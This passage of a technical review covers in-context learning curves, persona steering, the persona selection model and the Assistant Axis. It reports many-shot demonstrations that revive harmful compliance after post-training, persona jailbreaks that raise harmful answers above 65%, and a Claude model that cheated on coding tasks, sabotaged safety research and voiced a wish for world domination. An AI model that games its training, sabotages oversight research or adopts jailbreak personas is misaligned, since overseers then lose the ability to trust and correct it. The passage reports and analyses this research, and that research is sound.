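Given the first 5% of the curve, the Bayesian law made the best predictions. Given 10%, the power law was slightly better on average and better on all three of the deeper models. The Bayesian law's lead at 5% also depends on which probabilities are assumed to be equal. Under a different assumption, its error was 0.060, close to the power law's. Without any such assumption, its error was 0.182, the worst of all. The lead may therefore come as much from restricting the parameters as from Bayes' rule.

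GINC also lets us check the fitted parameters, since the true prior of each concept is one fifth. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, and K tended to rise with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer demonstrations are more informative. However, the fitted priors were further from equal when the demonstrations were short. A true prior can't depend on the length of demonstrations the model hasn't seen yet, so the fitted priors must partly reflect something else.

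The real models were seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets covered two kinds of reasoning question, three personality traits and compliance with harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for the logistic, 0.164 for the bounded power law and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic law's small advantage over the Bayesian law was. These errors come from fits to the whole curve except the last tenth of the context window, where many models deteriorated, so they don't measure how well the laws extrapolate.

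The Bayesian law has a lower average error than the power law only because of one combination of model and dataset, Gemma 7B on harmful requests, where its error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. Without that combination, the two averages are practically the same.

The error measure also gives little weight to the part of the curve that is most informative about the prior. It compares probabilities, so a law that predicts 0.01 when the true value is 0.0001 is penalised very little. In log-odds, however, that prediction is off by 4.6, which is equivalent to about four more demonstrations in the film example.

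Because non-Bayesian laws fit as well as Bayesian ones, Arora and colleagues conclude only that the behaviour of language models is compatible with Bayesian inference, not that the models are Bayesian learners.

### What post-training changes

If post-training only lowers the prior of an unwanted behaviour, the model can still produce it, and enough evidence in the prompt will bring it back. Anil and colleagues found a similar pattern in their power law. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the curve's starting loss but didn't reduce its exponent, so the model needed more demonstrations to produce the behaviour, but its loss fell no more slowly with each increase in their number.

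Arora and colleagues tested the idea on GINC by fine-tuning their models on text from one of the five concepts. After a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that concept, and larger models needed more training to reach this point. The per-example probabilities of the other four concepts also fell, after about the same amount of training at every model size. A little fine-tuning therefore changed mostly the prior, while more fine-tuning also damaged the model's knowledge of the other concepts.

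Arora and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text over another. The preferred text came from one concept. This training went further, lowering the per-example probabilities of all five concepts, including the favoured one. It rewards a wider gap between the probabilities of the two texts, and that gap can widen while both become less probable. All four laws also fitted worse as the training continued, which makes their parameters harder to interpret.

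Arora and colleagues compared two real models, Llama 3.1 8B Base and its instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Instruct had a lower fitted prior for compliance with harmful requests and for the three unwanted personality traits. With enough demonstrations, the posterior for each of these behaviours still saturated, with the fitted law giving nearly all its weight to the demonstrated behaviour. They interpret this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task.

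The fitted parameters other than the prior differ between the two models, though they should be the same if only the prior had changed. Arora and colleagues fitted answers that express a trait together with answers that reject it, and the ranges in the table cover both.

| Behaviour | K, Base | K, Instruct | Per-example probability, Base | Per-example probability, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
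| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

For harmful requests, the fitted probability of a demonstrated answer under its own task in Instruct is less than half that in Base. For the personality traits, it is much higher in Instruct, perhaps because instruction tuning makes a model more decisive on yes-or-no questions. K differs by at least a factor of two in every row. A lower K doesn't by itself mean slower learning, since evidence also depends on how far apart P₊ and P₋ are.

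I think the results support the claim that demonstrations could still bring the behaviour back in this model after instruction tuning. They don't support the stronger claim that the tuning left the model's knowledge of the task intact. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so even the weaker claim may not hold for current models.

The two laws also give different predictions of how much protection post-training provides. Under the Bayesian law, if each demonstration adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the unwanted task, a task that starts at odds of 1 to 100 needs 46 demonstrations to reach even odds. If post-training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 10,000, the task needs 92, and the entire curve moves right by 46 demonstrations. Under a power law with a floor of zero and α at 0.5, doubling C instead multiplies the number needed for any given probability by four, so 25 demonstrations become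 100 and 100 become 400.

An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by choosing a harmless behaviour and recording how many demonstrations the model needs to reach several probabilities of showing it, before and after post-training. If post-training adds the same number of demonstrations at every probability, it has changed the prior. If it multiplies the number by the same factor, the power law describes its effect better. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts a pattern between these two.

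### Power laws from attention

Anil and colleagues also show how attention could produce a power law. Their simplified model, based on the work on task vectors, has three steps. Early layers summarise each demonstration at its last token. One attention head then attends equally to all these summaries and passes on their average. The remaining layers use that average to answer the question.

With few demonstrations, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. Its typical distance from its long-run value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Small deviations in opposite directions have opposite effects on the answer, which cancel out over many prompts. The remaining effect depends on the square of the deviation, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The probability averaged over prompts therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent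 of 1, so doubling the number of demonstrations halves the remaining gap.

Attention to the first token in the prompt gives the same exponent. In the earlier example, the first token received nine times as much attention as each demonstration, so n demonstrations together received a share of n / (n + 9). The first token received the remaining 9 / (n + 9), which equals 1 / (1 + n/9). If the loss changes in proportion to the first token's share, it follows the bounded power law with n_c = 9 and α = 1.

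Arora and colleagues argue that the simplified model can't be the real mechanism, because it predicts a pure power law, while curves that level off at both ends fit real models better. This objection weakens the averaging argument, which holds only with many demonstrations, but it doesn't rule out the resting position, whose share of attention is finite at the start.

The evidence for the simplified model is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from single demonstrations, which supports the averaging step. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* found that the heads it selected for a task stayed consistent between four and ten demonstrations. But Wang and colleagues also found that heads attend more to informative demonstrations, so the attention isn't equal. Both derivations fix the exponent at 1, while the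 measured exponents often varied with model size. Anil and colleagues left tests of these mechanisms to future work.

Even a perfect power law wouldn't favour attention over Bayesian inference, because averaging Bayesian curves can also produce one. Suppose the gap shrinks exponentially in every prompt, as under the Bayesian law, but at different rates. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/9 per demonstration, the average gap is again 1 / (1 + n/9). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives a related result for learners in general. The fraction of situations not yet mastered falls exponentially when all are equally common, but follows a power law when a few are common and many are rare. Curves for individual prompts might separate the explanations even though averaged curves can't, because within each prompt the attention share follows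 the power law while the Bayesian gap falls exponentially.

### Predicting a curve in advance

Circuit researchers have studied one learning curve in detail, using a task devised by Park and colleagues. Sixteen unrelated words occupy the squares of a 4-by-4 grid, and the prompt lists the words visited by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model has to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word. Llama 3.1 8B assigned about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours after roughly 1,000 tokens.

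Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the model simply recalls which word followed the current one earlier in the context. Removing four induction heads lowered accuracy from 0.90 to about 0.60, and removing 32 lowered it to about 0.40, whereas removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Accuracy still rose with context after the induction heads were removed, but removing the heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the induction heads with their keys, stopped the rise altogether.

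This shows which heads the curve depends on, but it doesn't predict the curve. Any word that has already followed the current one must be its neighbour, so an ideal version of the recall rule would be almost perfectly accurate once the walk had visited every word, typically within about a hundred steps. The model took far longer, and the rule doesn't predict how much longer.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on the grid with walks on a ring of 16 words and fitted a curve like Bigelow and colleagues' to the results. They assumed that the model gives a lower prior to a graph with a longer description. The grid takes 96 bits to describe and the ring 64, and the fitted prior was indeed lower for the grid. They argue that this difference favours inference about the graph's structure, because induction heads would treat the two graphs alike. But with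 only two graphs, their formula can match any pair of priors. The grid also has 24 connections and the ring only 16, so each of the grid's connections recurs less often, and a circuit that recalls connections might also learn the grid more slowly.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence that the model represents which graph it is on. They added a direction separating grid from ring while the model processed a ring walk. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, while a direction computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. They conclude that the model probably combines recall with some representation of the whole graph. They tested their fitted curves on new sequences, but these came from the same graphs and mixtures, and the curves were derived from the belief model, not from a circuit.

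None of these circuit studies predicted a learning curve it hadn't been fitted to, and a search found no others that did. Such a prediction seems feasible, at least for simple tasks. At ten demonstrations, one could measure how the function-vector heads divide their attention between the demonstrations and the resting position. If the ratio is nine to one, as in the example, then n_c is 9 and α is 1 under the resting-position argument, and only the starting and final heights remain to be fitted. For the Bayesian account, one could estimate the evidence per demonstration from the same ten and predict an exponential approach to the final height. At 200 demonstrations, about 4% of the gap between the starting and final heights would remain under the attention account, and usually almost none under the Bayesian account.

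## Persona demonstrations combined with activation steering

Several formulas can fit a learning curve when only the number of demonstrations varies. Bigelow and colleagues demonstrated a persona in the prompt while also varying a steering vector added to the model's activations, then asked whether one equation could predict the combined effect. Their experiment tests the Bayesian account together with a claim about directions inside the network.

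### Yes-or-no questions in character

Each question asks the model, "Is the following statement something you would say?" The model answers yes or no, and the experimenters record the probability of the answer that fits a target persona. The five main personas express psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 statements and agrees with half of them, so a model can't imitate it by always answering yes.

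The demonstrations are earlier exchanges in the same chat, all answered as the persona would. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations across 25 values from 0 to 128, with 100 random sets for each. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The steering vector is the average activation at the final token of questions answered in character, minus the same average for questions answered out of character. Since the persona says yes and no equally often, the difference between the two words should mostly cancel out. Steering adds m times this vector at a single layer, and a negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

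### Building the equation

The equation gives the log-odds of the persona against any behaviour that doesn't match it. With no demonstrations and no steering, the log-odds equal b, which represents the prior. For a persona that post-training suppresses, b is negative.

Without a discount, N demonstrations would add γN to the log-odds, where γ is the evidence from each one. The discount introduced earlier reduces this to γN^(1−α).

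The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount β of the persona's direction d, and that other concepts have directions at right angles to d. A linear classifier can then read the log-odds of the persona as aβ plus a constant. Adding m·d to the hidden state raises β by m, so it raises the log-odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. In theory, a is the squared length of d. In practice, Bigelow and colleagues fit a to the data, because the vector they estimate may not be the model's true persona direction. The complete equation is

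log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The persona becomes more likely than its complement when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose b is −4 and both γ and α are 0.5. The demonstrations then add half the square root of N to the log-odds, which offsets b at N = 64. If steering adds 2, the demonstrations need to add only 2, and the persona reaches a probability of 50% at N = 16. The table gives the persona's probability.

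| Demonstrations | Steering adds −2 | No steering | Steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 144 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The discount increases the number of demonstrations that steering can replace. Without it, and with the same b and γ, the persona would take over at 8 demonstrations, and steering by 2 would replace 4 of them. With the discount, steering by 2 replaces 48. Undoing a push of −2 reduces the number needed by 80, because the later demonstrations add so little.

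### What the correlations measure

Bigelow and colleagues fit a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona, using 725 average probabilities. At the held-out steering strengths, the predicted and observed probabilities for Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.98, and the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97.

| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
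|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also gave a correlation of 0.98 for probabilities, although it adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. For personas that the models already tend towards, such as one interested in science, the correlation was 0.87. The equation therefore summarises a lot of behaviour with few parameters, including behaviour on the flipped financial labels, a task without personas.

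A correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right size. If the equation always predicted twice the true crossover point, the correlation would still be 1. Any model in which steering towards a persona reduces the number of demonstrations needed would also put the crossover points in the right order.

The held-out strengths mostly lie between strengths used for the fit, and the fit includes every number of demonstrations. The test therefore shows that the equation can interpolate between steering strengths. To test whether it can predict a learning curve, one could fit it to prompts with up to 16 demonstrations and predict the result at 128.

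### Where the discount comes from

Bigelow and colleagues derive the discount, which Bayes' rule doesn't imply, from earlier findings that the loss on demonstrated answers falls as a power law. But their final equation doesn't produce that power law. In the worked example, going from 64 to 256 demonstrations reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.018. A power law with α = 0.5 and a floor of zero would reduce it only to 0.35.

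The example also departs from Bayes' rule in its total loss. If the persona always gives the demonstrated answer, as Bigelow and colleagues assume when they calculate the evidence, a Bayesian reader gives the whole list of demonstrated answers a probability at least as high as its prior for the persona. Its total loss can't exceed the negative logarithm of that prior, however long the list is. When b is −4, the limit is about 4.0 nats, but the curve in the example accumulates more than 100 nats before the persona takes over.

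An experimenter could add up a real model's losses in the same way, with an allowance for statements on which the persona's answer is uncertain. The allowance should be small, because the probability of the persona's answer eventually approaches 1 in these experiments. If the total still far exceeds the limit, the model isn't weighing its demonstrations by Bayes' rule, even if an S-shaped curve fits its answers.

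The curves are harder to interpret because the equation is fitted to probabilities averaged over 100 sets of demonstrations and questions, and individual prompts may differ widely. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −4 and the other half have log-odds of 4, so the average probability is 0.50. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of every prompt, the average probability rises only to 0.56, an increase of 0.23 in log-odds. The fitted a may therefore be much smaller than the effect of steering on any one prompt.

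Bigelow and colleagues compare their averages to human judgements, which can be close to optimal across a group even when individual judgements are not. The comparison may be apt, but an average can look Bayesian even if no individual prediction is. Fitting the equation to individual prompts would show whether steering adds the same amount to each.

### The same curves without a belief

In a transformer, the log-odds between "yes" and "no" are the difference between the two tokens' scores. In a circuit explanation, training could contribute a default preference to this difference, attention heads a preference copied from the demonstrations, and steering a third amount. If these contributions are additive, the log-odds follow an equation of the same form as the Bayesian one. Any additive logistic model with the same three terms would produce the same surface, so a good fit doesn't show that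 the network represents a belief.

The additivity is still evidence against circuits in which steering strongly changes how the model uses demonstrations. If steering had made the model pay more attention to the demonstrations, each one would have counted for more and the learning curves would have become steeper. Instead, the data are close to what one would expect if steering adds a constant to the log-odds.

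Bigelow and colleagues interpret the constant as a change in the prior because it doesn't depend on the prompt. But a and b enter the equation only through the sum a·m + b. The behavioural data are equally consistent with steering acting like one extra piece of evidence that is always present, or changing the final scores without changing any belief.

The two accounts differ more in how they describe the demonstrations. In the equation, enough demonstrations can overcome any amount of negative steering, whereas the bounded copying that could explain the plateau with flipped labels can't. Suppose a head gives a resting position 64 times as much attention as each demonstration, and that attending only to demonstrations would add 8 to the log-odds. With N demonstrations, it adds 8N / (N + 64). With b at −4, the persona takes over at 64 demonstrations without steering, as in the earlier example.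 With steering, the crossover points are:

| Steering adds | Discounted Bayesian equation | Bounded attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| −2 | 144 | 192 |
| −4 | 256 | Never |

Strong negative steering distinguishes the two explanations, while positive steering barely does. An experimenter would have to choose a persona that the model normally adopts after a few demonstrations, so that the predicted crossovers fit in the prompt. The negative steering would also have to stay within the range where its effect on the log-odds is linear.

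### Where steering stops working

Bigelow and colleagues tried values of m from −10 to 10, but for Llama 3.1 8B the equation described the effect only from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. Outside these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5 even with many demonstrations, where the equation predicts near certainty. This may be because strong steering moves the activations outside the region that the later layers can process correctly, but Bayes' rule does not determine where that region ends.

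Steering also typically worked in only one or a few layers. Before running the larger experiment, Bigelow and colleagues chose the most effective layer in each model, which was 12 in Llama, 14 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. The effect at these layers suggests that something relevant to the persona is accessible there, but it doesn't explain how earlier layers collect the evidence or why adding the same kind of vector at other layers has little effect.

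In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The model might represent the persona nonlinearly or not represent it, or the method might have produced a poor vector. The model probably has some linear task directions, because Yan and colleagues found the usual task-vector geometry in it on word tasks such as translation, but it could represent personas differently.

Another result complicates the idea that demonstrations and steering move the model along the same direction. Bigelow and colleagues calculated further steering vectors for psychopathy in Llama, this time from questions preceded by demonstrations. The vector's direction changed abruptly after they added the first demonstration, and the new vectors had a weaker effect than the original when rescaled to its length. If the prompt only moved the model further along one fixed direction, the vectors should have stayed much more similar.

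Narcissism responded less to steering than the other four personas, and it needed more demonstrations before the model adopted it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that both effects come from a weaker signal for the persona. In the equation, a and γ can vary independently, but if demonstrations and steering share a direction, a persona with a small a should usually have a small γ too. One could also check this by comparing the 15 pairs of fitted values from the five personas and three models.

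### More than two possibilities

Each experiment with personas has only two concepts, the persona and its complement, so steering towards one is the same as steering away from the other. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) used six emotions instead. After each sentence of a story, a language model rated how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings of others, and the distances between the emotions helped to predict these changes.

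This conflicts with the derivation of the steering term, which assumes that the directions for different concepts are at right angles. An equation for several emotions would have to include the effect of each steering vector on every emotion. It would also need a different term for evidence, since one sentence can change a story's mood much more than another. *Stories in Space* therefore describes how the ratings move through a space of emotions instead of fitting a single curve to the number of sentences.

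Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested straight-line steering on a continuous range of beliefs. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with roughly the right mean and spread. Its activations for different means lay along a curve. When they steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the predictions around 500 had a much larger spread than the original distribution. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the original 100.

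Sarfati and colleagues interpret the larger spread as a side effect of leaving the curve, but a two-concept belief model would also predict it. If the language model were equally undecided between means of 300 and 700, averaging the two predictions would give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Averaging their log-probabilities instead would also give a mean of 500 but leave the standard deviation at 100. Two peaks in the steered prediction would suggest uncertainty between the two means, while one broad peak would better fit Sarfati and colleagues' explanation.

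The account has so far helped only a little in designing new interventions. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used it in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* to choose prompts for small models trained on two-symbol sequences, with mixed results compared to a standard method.

### Persona coefficients in the hidden states

Yan and colleagues looked for the belief itself in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used the approach from their dice experiments, but with personas for psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness. Each prompt lists up to 128 first-person statements that one persona would endorse, and ends with "Another statement about myself:". This ending is the same for every persona, so differences in the hidden state there must come from the statements.

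Yan and colleagues make each persona's task vector from three prompts of 128 statements that they don't use in the test. As with the dice, the coefficients on the three vectors add up to one, and they interpret these coefficients as the model's beliefs. With psychopathy prompts, the coefficient on the psychopathy vector rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the number of statements went from 0 to 128. Results were similar for the other two personas and for Qwen2.5 7B.

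With no statements, the three prompts are identical, so the calculation must give each persona a third. The starting value is therefore not evidence that the model gives the personas equal prior probability. The final value also partly results from the method, because the researchers made the task vectors from other prompts with 128 statements. The procedure gives an average coefficient of 0.94 on prompts of that kind, so 0.95 is about as high as one could expect.

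The intermediate values are more informative. In the table below, the second column gives the measured coefficient for psychopathy. The third gives the probability under Bayes' rule if every statement provides equal evidence, with the strength of that evidence chosen to match the measurement at 16 statements. The fourth gives the probability when the evidence is discounted with α = 0.68. The last column gives the share of the variation in the hidden state that the three vectors explain.

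| Statements | Measured | Equal evidence | Discounted evidence | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

A model that discounts evidence fits well up to 64 statements, unlike one that weights every statement equally. Beyond 64 statements, the measured coefficient rises much faster than the discounted model predicts, and the share of variation explained more than doubles. Both jumps occur when the test prompts reach the length of the prompts used to build the task vectors. Yan and colleagues subtract the average over the three personas at each length, but this wouldn't remove an effect of length that differs between personas. Building new vectors from prompts with 64 statements would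 test whether the jumps then occur at that length. Some of the increase could also be noise, because there are only three test sequences per persona.

Yan and colleagues also mixed statements from two personas. In prompts with 32 statements, the psychopathy coefficient rose almost linearly with the share of statements from that persona. Averaging the statements would produce this pattern. Bayes' rule could too, but only if each statement provides weak evidence. If each statement doubled the odds of its persona over the other, then 24 statements against eight would make the first persona 65,536 times as likely, and the coefficient should be almost 1.

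In Qwen, the coefficient was already close to its final value at layer 1. A single layer of attention can average information about words from all the statements, so the coefficient might mostly reflect vocabulary typical of each persona. This possibility makes a coefficient in an early layer weaker evidence that the model has adopted a character. It doesn't rule out Bayesian inference, since word counts could be good evidence about who is speaking.

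### Probability or log-odds?

The two studies disagree about what the position along a persona's direction represents. Bigelow and colleagues derive their equation by assuming that the position is proportional to the log-odds, while Yan and colleagues interpret the coefficient along that direction as a probability. The difference is largest when the model is nearly certain, because further evidence should then keep moving the hidden state if the position is proportional to the log-odds, but hardly move it if the position is a probability.

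The S-shaped response to steering supports the view that an activation's position along the steering direction represents log-odds rather than probability. If it represented probability, adding a fixed vector should raise the probability by a fixed amount until it reached 1. However, the response was roughly a straight line for steering strengths between −1 and 1, so the curve best distinguishes the two views at stronger values, where steering may also begin to break down.

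Yan and colleagues measured both the hidden state and the answers in a version of the experiment with yes-or-no questions and five personas. Llama's coefficient for the demonstrated persona had a correlation of 0.92 with the log-odds of its answer. Both rise with the number of demonstrations, so a high correlation is unsurprising. Comparing the coefficient with probability as well as log-odds would be more informative, especially near certainty.

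In this version, the coefficient reached only 0.67 to 0.72 after 128 exchanges. Yan and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no answer may reveal less about a persona than a whole statement. If only one of five personas would accept a statement, answering yes identifies that persona and provides 2.3 bits of information, while answering no only rules that persona out and provides 0.3 bits. Less informative answers could slow the rise, but under Bayes' rule they shouldn't keep the coefficient near 0.7 after so many exchanges.

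Nobody can check these coefficients against a true posterior, and Yan and colleagues didn't test whether changing them changes the model's behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues changed the activations, but they inferred the belief from the answers. Combining the two methods would be a stronger test. In the worked example, 64 demonstrations without steering and 16 demonstrations with steering that adds 2 both give the persona a probability of one half. If demonstrations and steering change the same internal belief, the persona coefficient should also be the same in both cases at some layer after the steering. Setting the coefficient to another value at that layer should then change both answers by the same amount.

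## The default Assistant persona

Bigelow and colleagues' equation represents a chat model's default only as b, the prior log-odds of a target persona, and b doesn't describe the character the model starts from.

Even when a prompt doesn't identify the speaker, the chat format usually provides a clue by marking whose turn it is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without this format. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the request as if it were a field in a computer notebook's metadata. They report that outside a dialogue, chat models usually behave much like base models, so the Assistant is mainly a default for filling in the Assistant's turn.

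### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues argue that a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is new, and several earlier writers had discussed it.

In its formal version, *The Persona Selection Model* says that pretraining produces a distribution over personas and that each post-training example is evidence about which one the Assistant is. An example pairs an input x with an answer y, and personas that would have answered y gain weight. The result is still a distribution, so the prompt can narrow it further:

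weight of a persona = weight after pretraining × p(training answers | persona) × p(prompt | persona).

This is Xie and colleagues' formula with training added as a second source of evidence. It includes the suggestion that post-training lowers the prior probability of unwanted behaviour. Under it, a long list of harmful demonstrations is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

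The main evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the post, describes a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the model did not express that desire. Under the selection model, cheating is evidence of a subversive character unless the prompt asks for it, in which case it is only evidence of obedience.

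A similar effect occurs when models learn to write insecure code. Suppose that careful, careless and malicious programmers have prior weights of 1,000, 100 and 1. A careful programmer writes insecure code unasked with probability 0.01, and the other two do so with probability 0.5. All three are equally likely to write it on request. The table shows the probability of each type of programmer.

| Character | Before training | After one insecure answer | After three | After three on request |
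|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90.8% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Careless | 9.1% | 82.6% | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| Malicious | 0.09% | 0.83% | 0.99% | 0.09% |

The malicious character becomes eleven times as probable but stays near 1%, because the code doesn't distinguish malice from carelessness.

### Objections to the selection model

One commenter on the post argued that the theory could have explained it just as well if the training had not made models malicious, because most people who write insecure code are careless. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

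One of the post's authors replied that malice only has to become more common than before training, as it does in the table, and that the training examples look deliberate. The author estimates that about a sixth of them insert an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. This reply is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for a strict Bayesian. If a malicious character were even twice as likely as a careless one to write each example, seven examples would make the malicious character the more probable one in the table, and further examples would make it nearly certain. Yet the same author notes that broadly malicious answers remain quite rare in the trained models. To explain this, a Bayesian must assume either that the examples barely distinguish the two characters or that repeated evidence should count for much less.

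In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The reader conceded that this result was harder to dismiss. An archaic name is better evidence of an old-fashioned speaker than of a modern one, so the theory would have had trouble explaining the opposite result.

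Another objection is that the Assistant has some skills that no character in the pretraining text had, such as using Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools. Marks and colleagues answer that the model learns that the Assistant knows the syntax. But Bayes' rule only describes selection among existing characters and can't give weight to one whose prior is zero, so post-training must sometimes refine the characters themselves.

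One reader preferred to describe the default in terms of circuits: some circuitry simulates authors in general, other circuitry determines which properties the author should have, and post-training fixes those properties. The reader considered this a small difference, but expected heavy reinforcement learning to gradually distort the existing character rather than switch the model to a different one.

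Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In one of their tests, the user's turn describes a coin toss that will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. When Claude continued the user's text, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Its base model showed no such preference. If post-training only selected a character for the Assistant's turns, it shouldn't affect which result Claude writes in the user's turn. Marks and colleagues accept that this finding counts against treating the trained model as purely a predictor of text, and they are unsure whether the theory will hold as post-training grows.

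The formula has hardly been used. A 2026 research proposal on the funding site Manifund aims to develop a formal account of persona selection and test it, but its only reported results are preliminary and come from a toy setting.

### A map of 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where the Assistant lies among other characters in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They used another language model to help list 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) and paired each with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role.

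Another language model classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play that still identified the model as an AI, or no role-play. The role vector is the residual stream averaged over the answers' tokens, usually at a middle layer. A role could have separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so each model produced 377 to 463 vectors.

Lu and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. In ordinary chat responses, these directions accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations, and much of the rest probably reflects each response's topic.

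The leading component was similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. Lu and colleagues also averaged the activations from answers given without a role. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles on each component, this default was only 0.03 from the nearer end of the leading component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine main components.

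The method did not guarantee this position, since the default wasn't one of the roles. But the leading direction depends on the list of roles, and a list with fewer mythical beings might have produced a different direction. The partial role-plays also matter because they include statements that the model is an AI, while the full role-plays do not. In every model, at least 100 roles contributed both a full and a partial role-play vector, so the leading direction may partly measure whether answers include such statements.

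The Assistant Axis is a simpler measure, calculated by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the default average. Any character would lie towards one end of an axis built this way, but this axis is informative because it closely matches the leading direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

To test whether post-training created this arrangement, Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on the answers that the chat version had written. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. The base model therefore distinguishes the characters in text it is given, although the result doesn't show that it would produce them itself.

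Steering provides a more independent test. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to more completions about being a therapist or consultant, and fewer about having a religious or spiritual purpose. This supports the claim that the Assistant draws on helpful human characters the network had already learned. The association with being an AI seems to have come later.

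### Steering and capping

Steering the chat models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles close to the default, which the models normally combine with their identity as an AI. Before steering, when Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer. After steering, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

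The axis also affects jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Every model gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the questions without such a character, and to at least 65.3% with one. A short description of a speaker therefore raised the odds of a harmful answer about fortyfold or more. Steering towards the Assistant substantially reduced harmful answers. The models usually still responded, but redirected the question to something harmless.

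Constant steering also changes answers that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

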